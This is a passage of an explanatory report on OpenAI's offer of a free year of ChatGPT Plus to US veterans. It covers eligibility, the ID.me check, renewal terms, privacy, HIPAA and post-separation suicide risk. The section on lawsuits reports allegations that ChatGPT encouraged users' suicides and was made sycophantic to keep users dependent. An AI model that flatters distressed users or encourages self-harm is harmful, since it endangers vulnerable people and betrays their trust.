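# OpenAI's effort to bring ChatGPT to US veterans

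## Leaving the US military and the help available before ChatGPT

Since November 2025, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has offered people leaving the US military a free year of its paid subscription. More than 20,000 people had redeemed the offer a year later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plus for veterans and servicemembers* (2026). Graham reported in *OpenAI seeks to grow ChatGPT use among veterans* (2026) that the company wants veterans to use the chatbot for help with benefits, new careers and the move to civilian life. The effort is open to question because ChatGPT can give wrong answers on matters where mistakes have serious consequences, such as disability compensation claims, and because OpenAI stands to gain paying customers.

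### Who leaves, and what they have to settle

A servicemember is a person now serving in one of the six US armed forces: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force or Coast Guard. *Servicemember to Veteran Transition* (Kamarck, Panangala and Bush, 2026), a briefing from Congress's research service, defines a veteran as anyone who has served a minimum period of active duty (full-time military service). Military retirees are the minority of veterans who draw a lifetime pension, normally after at least 20 years in uniform. According to *Military Transition Assistance Program (TAP)* (Kamarck, 2024), a first commitment typically runs four to six years, and more than 80% of those who enter active service leave before they qualify to retire.

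The typical person at separation (the end of active service, by retirement or otherwise) has no military pension and needs a job. Kamarck notes that many joined straight from high school or college and have never done a full-time job search. Even people with two decades of service may have little practice at writing résumés or interviewing, and they have to explain their work to employers who may not recognize any of their job titles.

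The move to civilian life involves more than finding work. Servicemembers receive basic pay, allowances for housing and food, and health care. Retirees can stay in TRICARE, the military's health plan, but most others have to get coverage through an employer, on the insurance market, or from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs health care and benefits for veterans. People leaving the military must also decide where to live, whether to study before looking for work, and whether to buy a home with a VA-backed loan.

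Injury makes leaving more complicated, because the same condition can fall under both VA's rules and the military's. VA pays disability compensation for conditions connected to service, and the military has its own rules for people whose health ends their career. Someone with a disability rating below 30% may receive a single severance payment from the military, while someone with a permanent and stable disability rated at 30% or more can receive a disability pension.

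In Pew Research Center's *The American Veteran Experience and the Post-9/11 Generation* (2019), a survey of US veterans, 35% said they had struggled to pay bills during their early years as civilians, and 16% had found it hard to get medical care for themselves or their families. Among those who had suffered post-traumatic stress, the shares were 61% and 42%.

### The Transition Assistance Program

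The government's main support for people about to leave the military is the Transition Assistance Program (TAP), a course of briefings and counselling. Congress first authorized a transition programme in its defence legislation for fiscal year 1991, when the military was shrinking with the end of the Cold War and many people faced losing a career they had expected to keep. The Department of Defense (DOD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, leads TAP. VA, the Department of Labor and several other agencies run parts of it. Most servicemembers with at least 180 continuous days of active duty must take part.

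The Department of Defense's *Transition Assistance Program Overview* describes a process that starts at least 365 days before separation. The servicemember meets a TAP counsellor, completes a self-assessment and drafts an individual transition plan, then receives more counselling on benefits and entitlements. Three days of classes follow, one from each of three agencies. DOD covers managing the move, planning finances and matching a military occupation to civilian ones; VA covers benefits and how to apply for them; and the Department of Labor covers looking for work. The servicemember then spends two days on one of four tracks: employment, vocational training, higher education or starting a business. A commander or deputy holds a "capstone" review at least 90 days before separation to check that the person has met the programme's standards and has a workable plan. Servicemembers can spread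 the classes over a year or take them on five consecutive days.

Many servicemembers miss this timetable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in December 2022 that 70% of servicemembers had not started TAP more than a year before leaving. Nearly a quarter of those who needed the most support did not attend the two-day track, although the services' policies required it.

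Attendance has since improved. *Mission Incomplete*, which Craig presented to a House subcommittee in March 2025 for the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW), cites DOD figures showing that nearly 177,000 people attended in 2023 and 65% of them began counselling on time. The 65% appears to include people with unplanned separations, all of whom met the rule by starting as soon as their orders arrived. Among people with a planned departure, only 52% started a year ahead. Of those at highest risk of a difficult transition, 17% still missed the two-day track.

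Craig also quoted servicemembers who had taken the course. One called it a "firehose of information", with no time to act on any of it. A Navy officer wanted to take it twice, because some of the material becomes relevant only later. Others asked for classes by type of separation, because a retiree, a person leaving on medical grounds and a 23-year-old at the end of a contract need different things. The comments came from people who had used a VA scheme for filing disability claims before discharge, so they are weak evidence of how common each complaint is. But they describe a weakness in any course of this kind, which people take once, in a group, while still working full time. Craig adds that many veterans struggle in the six to twelve months after separation (when the risk of suicide is also higher), after TAP is over.

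In May 2025, the heads of DOD and VA, Pete Hegseth and Doug Collins, planned a review of the transition programmes (Shane, 2025, *Hegseth, Collins promise fixes to post-military transition programs*).

### VA, the GI Bill and veterans service organizations

After veterans leave the military, VA becomes their main public source of help. Its benefits include medical care, disability compensation, life insurance, home loans, job training and support for homeless veterans. 73% of veterans told Pew Research Center that they had received VA benefits. Veterans were divided on VA's performance, with 46% rating it excellent or good and 52% only fair or poor.

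The GI Bill, first passed in 1944, is the best known of the education benefits. The current version, the Post-9/11 GI Bill, pays for up to 36 months of study or training. A veteran with at least three years of active duty since September 2001 can get full in-state tuition at a public university, plus a monthly housing allowance and some money for books. Veterans who served for less time get a smaller share. A veteran who uses those months on a poor course generally does not get them back, so good advice on which course to take is valuable.

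For benefits claims, veterans can also go to a veterans service organization, a nonprofit such as the VFW or the American Legion. Many employ accredited representatives, whom VA has approved to help veterans prepare and pursue claims, and their help is free. Since January 2024, VA's day within TAP has included these representatives. According to Craig, those from the VFW usually get about fifteen minutes, during which they file no claims and ask nobody to sign anything. They then stay to answer questions and book appointments. They briefed nearly 24,000 people in 2023 and 37,000 in 2024. That growth is large, though the VFW has reason to present the numbers well because it wants Congress to write the arrangement into law. The same version of the course was still running in July 2026, when My Air Force Benefits' *Level up your transition with a free VA Benefits and Services course* (2026)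 promoted it to people about to leave the military.

### What the spending buys

The federal government spends more than $13 billion a year on programmes to help veterans into civilian careers, according to 2024 research by RAND, a nonprofit research institute. RAND also concluded that little is known about how well those programmes improve veterans' careers. FedScoop's *OpenAI offers year of free ChatGPT to service members, veterans* noted another finding, more directly relevant to OpenAI's plans, that few programmes aim to help veterans translate their skills into terms that fit civilian jobs.

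Some help with translating military skills into civilian terms does exist. TAP spends part of a day on it, and GAO's *Helping Service Members Transition Back to Civilian Life* describes a DOD programme that matches military training with civilian occupations and helps people get the credentials they need. Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general on OpenAI's board, told reporters at the launch that the country had generally done well at helping veterans translate their skills, and gave the GI Bill as an example. This seems to conflict with RAND's finding, though the two may be about different things. The GI Bill pays for new qualifications, which doesn't help veterans describe the skills they already have.

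A chatbot might plausibly be useful for rewriting a military record in civilian language, which is in an area where little help is available. RAND's other finding makes any benefit harder to judge, because without good measurements of what existing programmes achieve, there is no baseline against which to compare a chatbot.

### Where OpenAI's figures come from

OpenAI and the press coverage of its launch relied on three numbers to show the need. All three have some basis, but they vary widely in age and in what they measured.

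A fair reading of the sources is that between 150,000 and a little over 200,000 people leave the US military each year, so the "hundreds of thousands" in OpenAI's *Free ChatGPT for transitioning U.S. servicemembers and veterans* (2025) is generous. FedScoop gave roughly 200,000 and attributed the figure to the Department of Veterans Affairs' (VA) part of the Transition Assistance Program (TAP). VA's web page *Your VA Transition Assistance Program (TAP)*, archived in December 2020, already gave "about 200,000", and Sisk (2026) used the same number that July in *Job search ‘coaches’ gear up to help transitioning troops meet AI challenge*. Kamarck cites a DOD budget document for an estimate of over 200,000, which includes both regular troops and reservists coming off active duty. That estimate is a round planning figure, not a count for a particular year. RAND's figure of more than 150,000 active-duty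 members a year apparently covers a narrower group.

OpenAI's announcement also says that nearly half of post-9/11 veterans found the adjustment to civilian life difficult. It gives no source, but the figure matches a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, in which 32% of post-9/11 veterans called their readjustment somewhat difficult and 16% very difficult. Military Times' *Younger veterans more likely to struggle after leaving the military* (2019) reported the total as 47%, compared with 21% for older generations. The post-9/11 group was small, with nearly 500 people according to AFBA, an association that insures military families. Pew excluded reservists who had only trained and National Guard members who had been activated only by a state governor.

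This is a respectable source, and OpenAI quotes it fairly. But it asked broadly how hard people had found it to readjust, and some were looking back more than a decade. The answers varied most with what had happened to people during service. Readjusting had been difficult for 46% of veterans with combat experience, 18% of those without it, and 66% of those who had suffered post-traumatic stress. Preparation is a poor explanation for the gap between generations, because older and younger veterans were equally likely to say the military had prepared them well. Much of the difficulty behind the "nearly half" figure may therefore be of a kind that a better résumé would not help with.

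The third number is the weakest. Katrina Mulligan, who leads national security partnerships at OpenAI for Government, told reporters at the launch that "nearly 70% of veterans say finding employment is their biggest challenge", and FedScoop quoted her without giving a source for the figure. The closest match is *Veterans' employment challenges* (2012), a study by the insurance company Prudential Financial, supported by a veterans' group. Prudential's press release, *Veterans cite finding a job greatest challenge when returning to civilian life*, reports that 69% of 1,845 veterans gave "finding a job" as the greatest challenge in their transition.

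If that is the source, Mulligan used the present tense for a finding nearly fourteen years old. Prudential ran the survey online between December 2011 and January 2012, when US unemployment was above 8% and troops were coming home from Iraq. By 2019, Military Times reported, unemployment among veterans of the Iraq and Afghanistan era had reached historic lows, although it was still higher than the rate for all veterans. The wording is also ambiguous. According to the release, 60% found it their "most significant challenge" to explain how their military experience translates into skills an employer wants, while 46% pointed to competition from people who had been in the workforce longer and 43% to a lack of education for specific roles. Those shares add up to 149%, so people must have been able to give several answers. If the question about the transition as a whole worked the same way, 69%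 is the share who named work as a major challenge, which is a weaker claim than Mulligan's.

The exact percentage reflects the job market of 2012, but the need is real. Finding employment was still among the main worries in the VFW's more recent survey, alongside living with service-connected disabilities.

### What ChatGPT is and why it can be wrong

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot that answers typed or spoken questions in ordinary prose. Its answers come from a language model, a very large mathematical function that OpenAI first trains to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model builds each answer one piece of text at a time, calculating how likely each possible next piece is, picking one and adding it to what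 is already there. No step in this process guarantees that the answer is true. The likeliest words are usually right when thousands of documents repeat a fact, but when the fact is obscure or has recently changed, as with the evidence VA wants for an unusual condition, the model may produce a fabrication, a false statement presented as fact (many people call it a "hallucination"). This happens partly because training often rewards a good guess more than an admission of ignorance. ChatGPT can also search the web and read documents that a user uploads, which often helps, but the model still composes its answer in the same way and can misread a page or add to it. A fabricated deadline looks exactly like a real one, so a person who is new to VA's rules will have difficulty telling them apart.

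## The free year offered in November 2025 and its terms

OpenAI announced the free year on 10 November 2025, the day before Veterans Day. Servicemembers due to separate within 12 months, and veterans who had separated within the past 12 months, could get ChatGPT Plus free for a year. Plus cost $20 a month, so the offer was worth $240 at the list price.

Plus is a personal subscription with higher limits and more features than the free version of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, subscribers can send more messages, choose from more models, and get faster replies and priority access at busy times. They can also hold voice conversations, generate images, upload files and use Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Usage caps still apply. File uploads may be the most useful of these features for people leaving the military, who can ask about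 a benefits letter or an old performance review without retyping it, but they also raise the hardest privacy questions.

### What OpenAI announced, and who was behind it

OpenAI listed five uses for the subscription:

- rewriting a résumé so that military experience makes sense to a civilian employer
- practising job interviews and getting feedback
- getting plain explanations of benefits, forms and paperwork
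- making plans for housing, education, relocation and finances
- getting help at any time, without waiting or making an appointment

The last item is really a feature of the other four, but it is a chatbot's clearest advantage over the Transition Assistance Program (TAP). People take that course only once, but they can go back to a chatbot when questions come up later.

Mistakes matter more for some of these uses than for others. Veterans can spot an error in a résumé because they know what they did in the military, but they will find it much harder to spot one in an explanation of VA's rules.

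The idea came from OpenAI employees. Vikki Lampton, an Army veteran, and Troy Peterson, who has also served, pushed the company to make the offer. Lampton told reporters about relying on ChatGPT to organize and brainstorm, then teaching other veterans to use it to describe their experience, understand benefits and even start a business. According to FedScoop, Lampton was struck by how quickly they learned and "how much more confident they felt". This was the closest OpenAI came to giving evidence of benefit at the launch. The account is first-hand, but Lampton was an enthusiast mentoring these veterans, and people can also feel more confident after a wrong answer.

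Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI for Government presented the offer on a press call on Friday 7 November. Mulligan said the subscription came with more than 100 example chats, an introductory video and training through the OpenAI Academy. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency and joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, also spoke on the call. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI offers US veterans free year of its ChatGPT Plus service*, Nakasone cited his recent return to civilian life in arguing for adding technology to what TAP provides. Reporters asked how ChatGPT would respond to veterans in distress.

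OpenAI had previously offered free or discounted versions of ChatGPT to students and educators, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers free ChatGPT Plus to help veterans*, which called the veterans' offer a "pilot program". OpenAI's announcement doesn't use that term, and the terms in force in August 2026 set no closing date.

### Not a VA or Pentagon programme

OpenAI, a private company, runs the free-year program, and Nextgov reported that the offer was not affiliated with VA or the Department of Defense. Servicemembers therefore have to find it and sign up themselves, and ChatGPT's explanations of benefits are not official VA advice, even when they are correct.

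An OpenAI spokesperson told FedScoop that the company looked forward to partnering with both departments as it carried out the offer. It had no agreement with either department to do so at the time.

The Pentagon has since adopted ChatGPT for use in military jobs. On 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, it added an OpenAI product to the AI tools it approves for unclassified work, as Tucker reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A soldier who uses it at work still needs a personal account to redeem the free year.

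### Who can redeem the offer

*ChatGPT Plus for Service Members, Veterans & Retirees* sets out OpenAI's terms for the offer. As of August 2026, it was open to servicemembers leaving active duty within the next 12 months and to veterans, including retirees, who had left within the past 12 months, with each period measured as 365 days. Veterans who had left earlier were ineligible, even if they were still looking for work. If between 150,000 and 200,000 people leave each year, about 300,000 to 400,000 are within the two-year window at any time.

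The window opens around the time TAP is supposed to start, so a servicemember who follows the official timetable could have ChatGPT Plus from the first counselling session.

Each person can redeem the offer once. They can't sell it, pass it to a spouse or combine it with another promotion. OpenAI included a question in the terms about what happens if a planned separation date moves, and answered only that the offer "is available for only one redemption at this time". On a plain reading, a servicemember who redeems the offer and then decides to stay in for another two years will not get a second free year when they leave.

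The free year also works only on a personal account. An account that belongs to an Enterprise workspace (the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organizations) can't redeem it, even if the user switches to a personal workspace first. People who already pay for Plus through the web should leave their subscription running, because OpenAI applies the free year to it directly. Those who subscribed through a phone's app store must wait until that subscription ends before redeeming the offer.

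### The identity check

At the launch, OpenAI used SheerID, a company that checks whether customers qualify for special offers. SheerID confirmed people's military status and sent out codes for the free year, according to *OpenAI Offers ChatGPT Plus Free for Veterans* (2025). SheerID described its job as making sure that only eligible members of the military community got the offer. (Nextgov's report has Mulligan calling the company "ShareID", which is a misspelling.)

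By August 2026, OpenAI had moved the check to ID.me, an online identity service. It gave no reason in the terms. One advantage for veterans is that VA accepts ID.me for signing in to its own website, so some will already have an account. The check now works as follows:

1. The person opens the offer's page on the ChatGPT website and signs in to the personal account that should get the free year.
2. They select "Verify with ID.me", then sign in to ID.me or create an account there.
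3. ID.me checks whether they are a servicemember, veteran or retiree.
4. They select "Allow" to let ID.me share the result with OpenAI.
5. If ID.me does not supply the date when their service ends, ChatGPT asks them to type it in.
6. ChatGPT shows the words "Eligibility confirmed", and they select "Claim offer". Someone who doesn't yet have Plus may then go through a checkout page.

People should check that the promotion appears on the checkout page before they finish. If it is missing, OpenAI tells them to stop and contact support.

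The fifth step looks like a weak point. OpenAI describes no further check on a date that someone types in, so enforcing the 365-day limit for those people may depend largely on their honesty. The company reserves the right to cancel the offer, or the whole account, if it suspects fraud.

An honest user is more likely to have trouble with the first step. ID.me's record of a person can be linked to only one ChatGPT account at a time. If someone starts the check on the wrong account, support staff may be able to reset it. Once that person has redeemed the offer, OpenAI will not move it to another account.

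### Renewal and early cancellation

The free year starts on the day a person redeems it, whatever their separation date. It then becomes a paid subscription that renews each month at the standard rate until the subscriber cancels.

A veteran who cancels on the first day can lose the whole free year. Many people cancel free trials that early so they don't forget later, and most trials let them keep access until the end of the period. For this offer, OpenAI says in one part of the terms that access "may end immediately" after cancellation, and in another that it does end. The company will not restore the offer afterwards.

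A subscriber who doesn't want to pay therefore has to remember to cancel a year later. In its general rules for promotions, OpenAI advises people to cancel at least 24 hours before renewal. Someone who redeemed the offer on the web must cancel through the subscription settings on the website, because they can't do it in the mobile app. Under the same general rules, the months of a promotion must be consecutive, so a veteran can't pause the subscription for months when they don't need it.

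These terms are common among subscription businesses, and OpenAI states them openly, but they favour the company. They contain no promise of a reminder before the first charge. A reminder, or a free year that ended without a charge, would have protected people who are busy or short of money. The first free years ran out on 10 November 2026, a day before OpenAI published its count of redemptions.

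OpenAI had made no substantive changes to the terms by the end of August 2026. The price of Plus has not changed either. OpenAI still listed it at $20 a month in late October, with no annual option, and Levytam (2026) gave the same price on 2 December in *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan*.

People who let the subscription lapse can keep using the free version, which has lower limits and may show ads. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would soon test ads in the United States on the free version and on ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription, while Plus would stay ad-free.

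### A worked example

If a soldier redeemed the offer on 15 November 2025, five days after the launch, and separated on 1 March 2026, the free year would cover the last 106 days of service and the first 259 days of civilian life. It would end on 15 November 2026. This example assumes that the terms of August 2026 already applied.

OpenAI charges $20 a month, before any tax, starting on or about that day. To avoid paying anything, the soldier should cancel by 14 November. If they forget until 1 March 2027, the first anniversary of their separation, they will have made four payments, totaling $80. If they forget for a full year, they will have paid $240, as much as the free year was worth.

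If the soldier had cancelled on the day of separation to be safe, they could have lost all 259 remaining days of service, worth about $170 at $20 a month.

Redeeming later would have moved the whole year:

| Date of redemption | Free year ends | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | 15 November 2026 | Last three and a half months of service, first eight and a half months after it |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 March 2027 | The whole first year after separation |
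| 1 March 2027 (last eligible day) | 1 March 2028 | The second year after separation |

For a soldier willing to pay for Plus when it isn't free, continuous access from 15 November 2025 to 1 March 2027 costs about $80 whether they redeem the free year early or at separation. They pay for the last four months if they redeem early, or the first four if they subscribe first and redeem at separation.

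The redemption date matters more to someone who will never pay for Plus. Redeeming in November gives them Plus while they write a first résumé and go to interviews. But the free year then runs out less than nine months after separation, and Craig told Congress that many veterans struggle between the sixth and twelfth months. A soldier could instead use the free version of ChatGPT while still serving and redeem the offer when they leave. That seems better for anyone who expects a long job search or a slow benefits claim, but worse for anyone who needs a job lined up before their military pay stops.

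### What ID.me passes to OpenAI

Before ID.me releases any data, it shows the user a consent screen listing each piece of data the other organization has requested (ID.me, 2021). The user reviews the list and then selects "Allow" (ID.me, 2025). ID.me also says it audits requests so that an organization can ask only for data reasonably connected with its purpose.

OpenAI's terms indicate some of the information it receives from ID.me. OpenAI learns whether ID.me has confirmed the person as a servicemember, veteran or retiree, and the date their service ends, if ID.me has one. It must also receive something that identifies the person's ID.me record, since it can tell when that record is already linked to another ChatGPT account. The terms don't give a full list, so the consent screen is the place to check for anything else, such as a name or email address.

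ID.me itself may hold much more. VA tells veterans who verify their identity for its website that ID.me may collect a photo or a Social Security number. The check for the free year may ask for less, because it has to establish military status, whereas VA needs to know exactly who is signing in. ID.me told a Montana legislative committee that users can withdraw consent at any time in their account settings. Withdrawal stops further sharing, but the wording does not cover data that an organization already has.

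### Chats and model training

By default, OpenAI may use conversations on personal accounts to train its models, including those on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. It does not, by default, train on conversations in the versions it sells to businesses and universities. The free year works only on personal accounts, so everyone who redeems it starts with training switched on unless they had already turned it off.

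Users can switch off "Improve the model for everyone" on the website by opening the account menu and selecting "Settings" and then "Data controls". On a phone, the same setting is under the profile icon in the sidebar. The change applies to every device where the user is signed in, and they keep their chat history. Voice mode has a separate control.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* describes two limits on opting out of training. Opting out covers only new conversations, so a veteran who wants to keep their medical or financial details out of training would need to change the setting before the first chat. And if a veteran who has opted out rates an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training. Someone who marks down a bad answer about their disability rating could unintentionally let OpenAI train on everything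 they wrote before it.

OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, which is a weaker commitment than promising to remove it.

For a single sensitive question, a user can open a temporary chat. OpenAI does not train on temporary chats or show them in the chat history, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, the rules for ordinary chats apply.

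### How long OpenAI keeps chats

An ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and archiving only hides it. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days.

OpenAI makes two exceptions. It can keep a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account, and it can keep a chat longer if security or the law requires it. The legal exception has mattered in practice, and OpenAI has had to explain to users how a court order in its dispute with the *New York Times* affected their data.

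ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the conversation, and deleting the conversation does not delete that copy. A veteran who uploads discharge papers or a medical report and then deletes the chat may still have the document in their account.

### Medical records and HIPAA

Veterans have a particular reason to show ChatGPT their medical records, because disability compensation claims depend heavily on them. OpenAI's list of uses includes explaining "benefits, forms and paperwork", and a veteran might paste in a doctor's report and ask what it means for a claim.

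The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health-privacy law, almost certainly doesn't protect the copy that ends up in ChatGPT. HIPAA applies to "covered entities" (health-care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process health data for them) and to their "business associates" (companies that handle patient data on their behalf). When a person uses ChatGPT for themselves, OpenAI is neither. Specialists who spoke to CyberScoop for *Your AI doctor doesn’t have to follow the same privacy rules* said OpenAI and its competitors were almost certainly not covered entities.

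The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, has published guidance on a similar case, in which a patient tells a hospital to send records to an app that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. HIPAA stops applying to the information once the app receives it, and the hospital is not responsible for what the app does next. HHS was writing about records that a hospital sends, but a patient who pastes in the same records gives them to the same kind of company. HIPAA still protects the hospital's own copy.

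The veteran loses some legal safeguards. HIPAA requires the organizations it covers to maintain reasonable security for health data and to notify people after certain breaches. OpenAI encrypts chats and has its own privacy rules, but these are largely the company's own commitments. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) quoted Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, who pointed out that the United States has no general privacy law that would apply instead.

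Consumer health data laws in Washington state and Nevada may still cover some of what users share, as OpenAI acknowledges in its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that mislead consumers, as Paubox (2026), which sells secure email to health-care providers, noted in a post on OpenAI's health features. Paubox has a commercial interest in stressing the risks, but its account of HIPAA agrees with the official guidance.

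Since 23 July 2026, US adults have been able to connect their medical provider accounts to ChatGPT instead of pasting in their records. ChatGPT then draws on the records when they seem relevant. Paubox reported that the company supplying the connections can also reach VA records. HIPAA doesn't cover records shared with ChatGPT either way. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* states that the feature is not meant for covered entities and that the company offers no Business Associate Agreement, the contract that would subject it to HIPAA's duties.

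OpenAI treats connected records differently from pasted ones when it trains its models. Under the notice of 19 November 2026, it does not train its main models on the connected records themselves or use them to target ads. It may train on conversations that refer to those records, depending on the user's settings. A report pasted into an ordinary chat is part of the conversation, so the default setting allows training on all of it. The "Improve the model for everyone" switch controls training on both kinds of conversation.

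These commitments have already changed once. In January 2026, when OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the health feature, Axios reported that the company would keep health information separate from other chats and not train on it. By November, ChatGPT could use connected records in any conversation. OpenAI still promised not to train on the records, but the promise no longer covered everything the user and ChatGPT wrote about them. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had warned in remarks quoted by Paubox that OpenAI "is only bound by its own disclosures and promises" and can change its terms at any time.

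Users can remove connected records more easily than pasted ones. If they disconnect a provider, OpenAI deletes the synced records within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated from those records in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation.

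## Veterans in distress, a question raised at the launch

When OpenAI presented the free year to reporters in November 2025, Nextgov asked what the company was doing for the mental health of the people who would use it. Nextgov had good reason to ask, because people who have just left the military die by suicide at a much higher rate than people still serving, and OpenAI already faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged users to take their own lives. None of the uses OpenAI listed for the subscription involved mental health, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rejected claim or a failed interview may well go on to tell it how they feel.

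Veterans and servicemembers in crisis can reach the Veterans Crisis Line, which is free and confidential, by calling 988 and then pressing 1.

### How much the risk rises after separation

Nextgov quoted GAO's figure that the suicide rate in the first year after leaving the military was about 2.5 times the active-duty rate. Hundrup and Sawyer (2024) presented this figure to a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf in *DOD and VA Transition Programs*, adding that the first-year rate was about twice the rate for all veterans.

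GAO cited *Association of Suicide Risk With Transition to Civilian Life* (Ravindran, Morley and colleagues, 2020) for the number, but it goes back to *Time-varying associations of suicide with deployments, mental health conditions* (Shen, Cunha and Williams, 2016). The 2016 paper covered all US military personnel between 2001 and 2011, nearly 3.8 million people. It estimated the hazard of suicide, meaning the chance that a person alive in one quarter of the year dies by suicide in the next. The hazard was 2.49 times as high in the first year after separation, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.12 to 2.91. The model also included deployments, mental health diagnoses and stressful events. This is strong evidence, but the newest data were 14 years old when OpenAI made its offer, and the study period included the years of heavy fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

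Ravindran and colleagues' own, newer data covered 1.87 million people who left active service between 2010 and 2017. Suicide rates rose during the first months after separation, generally peaked between six and twelve months, and then fell only modestly over six years. By the time of the peak, the free year may already have run out for someone who redeemed it early. Over the whole period, the rate was 43 per 100,000 people a year, nearly twice that of US adults of the same age and sex.

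The risk varied widely around the average. People who left at 17 to 19 had about 4.5 times the hazard of those who left at 40 or older, and former soldiers and Marines had about 1.5 times the hazard of people from the Air Force. Among those with less than two years of active service, the rate reached 85 per 100,000 between the third and sixth months. Ravindran and colleagues suspected that many of them had left because of an injury, a mental health problem or a disciplinary matter, but had no data to check this.

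At a rate of 43 per 100,000, a group of 20,000 recent veterans, about as many people as redeemed the offer in its first year, would lose roughly nine people to suicide each year. This is a rough guide, because some of OpenAI's users were still serving and the users may differ from the veterans in the study. With numbers this small, a few more or fewer deaths could easily be chance, so counting deaths would not show whether ChatGPT was helping or harming these users. Any useful evidence has to come from ChatGPT's responses to people in distress and what those people do next.

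Human outreach misses many of the people at risk. DOD's inTransition programme is meant to keep people connected to mental health care as they leave the military. In 2022 it failed to connect with more than 70% of the eligible servicemembers it had identified, partly because it relied on phone calls. It also enrolled most people two to three months after separation, when some may already have had a gap in their care. VA's Solid Start programme, which calls new veterans at about 90, 180 and 365 days, did better. In 2021, according to Hundrup and Sawyer, it reached 75% of the veterans who had seen a mental health professional in the year before they left.

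Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that troops generally don't seek mental health care during their careers because of stigma and fears about what it could do to their prospects. A chatbot is an attractive alternative, whether or not OpenAI intended it for this, because it is available at any hour and troops can use it without telling anyone in their chain of command.

### What OpenAI says ChatGPT does

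On 27 October 2025, two weeks before the launch, OpenAI wrote in a post that it had recently updated ChatGPT's default model to better recognize and support people in distress. A spokesperson pointed to this work when Nextgov asked about servicemembers. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of mental or emotional distress, de-escalate the conversation and guide the person toward real-world help. If ChatGPT has information that the user is a servicemember or veteran, its suggestions include services specific to veterans. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had done "quite a bit of testing on this", but Nextgov reported no results. OpenAI made the same points to FedScoop by email and said it would continue its research with experts.

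The condition about knowing that the user has served is a limitation, because ChatGPT has that information only if the user has said so or uploaded something like a discharge paper, or if it has stored the fact from an earlier conversation. Someone who writes only that they can't sleep and see no point in going on hasn't indicated that they served. ChatGPT might then correctly suggest calling 988 but leave out the instruction to press 1, which connects a caller to the veterans' service.

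An identity check confirmed the military status of everyone who redeemed the free year, so OpenAI has information that the model may lack. The company could pass it to the model in every conversation, but it didn't say at the launch whether it does. Some veterans might dislike having their service attached to every chat, which would be a reason to ask them first. Until OpenAI makes this clear, veterans who want advice suited to them should mention their service, especially in a temporary chat, which may start without any stored context.

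The other steps are harder to judge from the outside. Recognizing distress is easy when someone states a plan to die and much harder when they joke about dying or mention it in passing while asking about rent.

### The lawsuits by late 2026

Litigation against OpenAI has grown a great deal since the launch. On 1 December 2026, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated lawsuits. The father in that family alleges that ChatGPT's dark philosophical discussions led his 15-year-old son to suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed the suit with other lawyers, accuses OpenAI of negligence. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another case, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

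Many of the private cases are now combined in a single California proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida also sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed without basis that its products were safe. The harms they cite include promoting suicide or failing to discourage it, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

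The states also complain of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This could be dangerous in a conversation about suicide, because a person in despair may want the model to agree that their situation is hopeless. Sycophancy is a plausible side effect of training a model to give answers that people rate highly, since people often like being agreed with. But the states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion to keep users engaged and make them dependent.

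These are allegations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold an AI developer responsible, which is the central legal question. The states' cases rely heavily on risks to children, so even if the states win, the rulings might do little to clarify what OpenAI owes an adult veteran. The private suits could matter more because they concern what ChatGPT told particular people in distress.

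### A test with four fictional veterans

Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk*, tested how well chatbots could judge a veteran's risk of suicide. They ran the test in July 2024 on ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Gemini, so the results are dated. The study is still useful because it used veterans' cases and compared the models with clinicians who treat veterans.

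The researchers used written descriptions of four fictional veterans from an earlier study. One, "Bill", was a homeless 55-year-old who had attempted suicide before, had guns within reach and had rehearsed shooting himself. The researchers gave each model a description along with VA's guide to rating risk, which separates acute risk (over minutes to days) from chronic risk (over a longer period). The model rated both from 1 to 9, then chose a level of care from 1 (hospital) to 4 (no further action). Each model did this ten times per veteran, making 120 sets of ratings. For comparison, the researchers used ratings from 42 clinicians in the earlier study, each of whom had rated some of the same cases.

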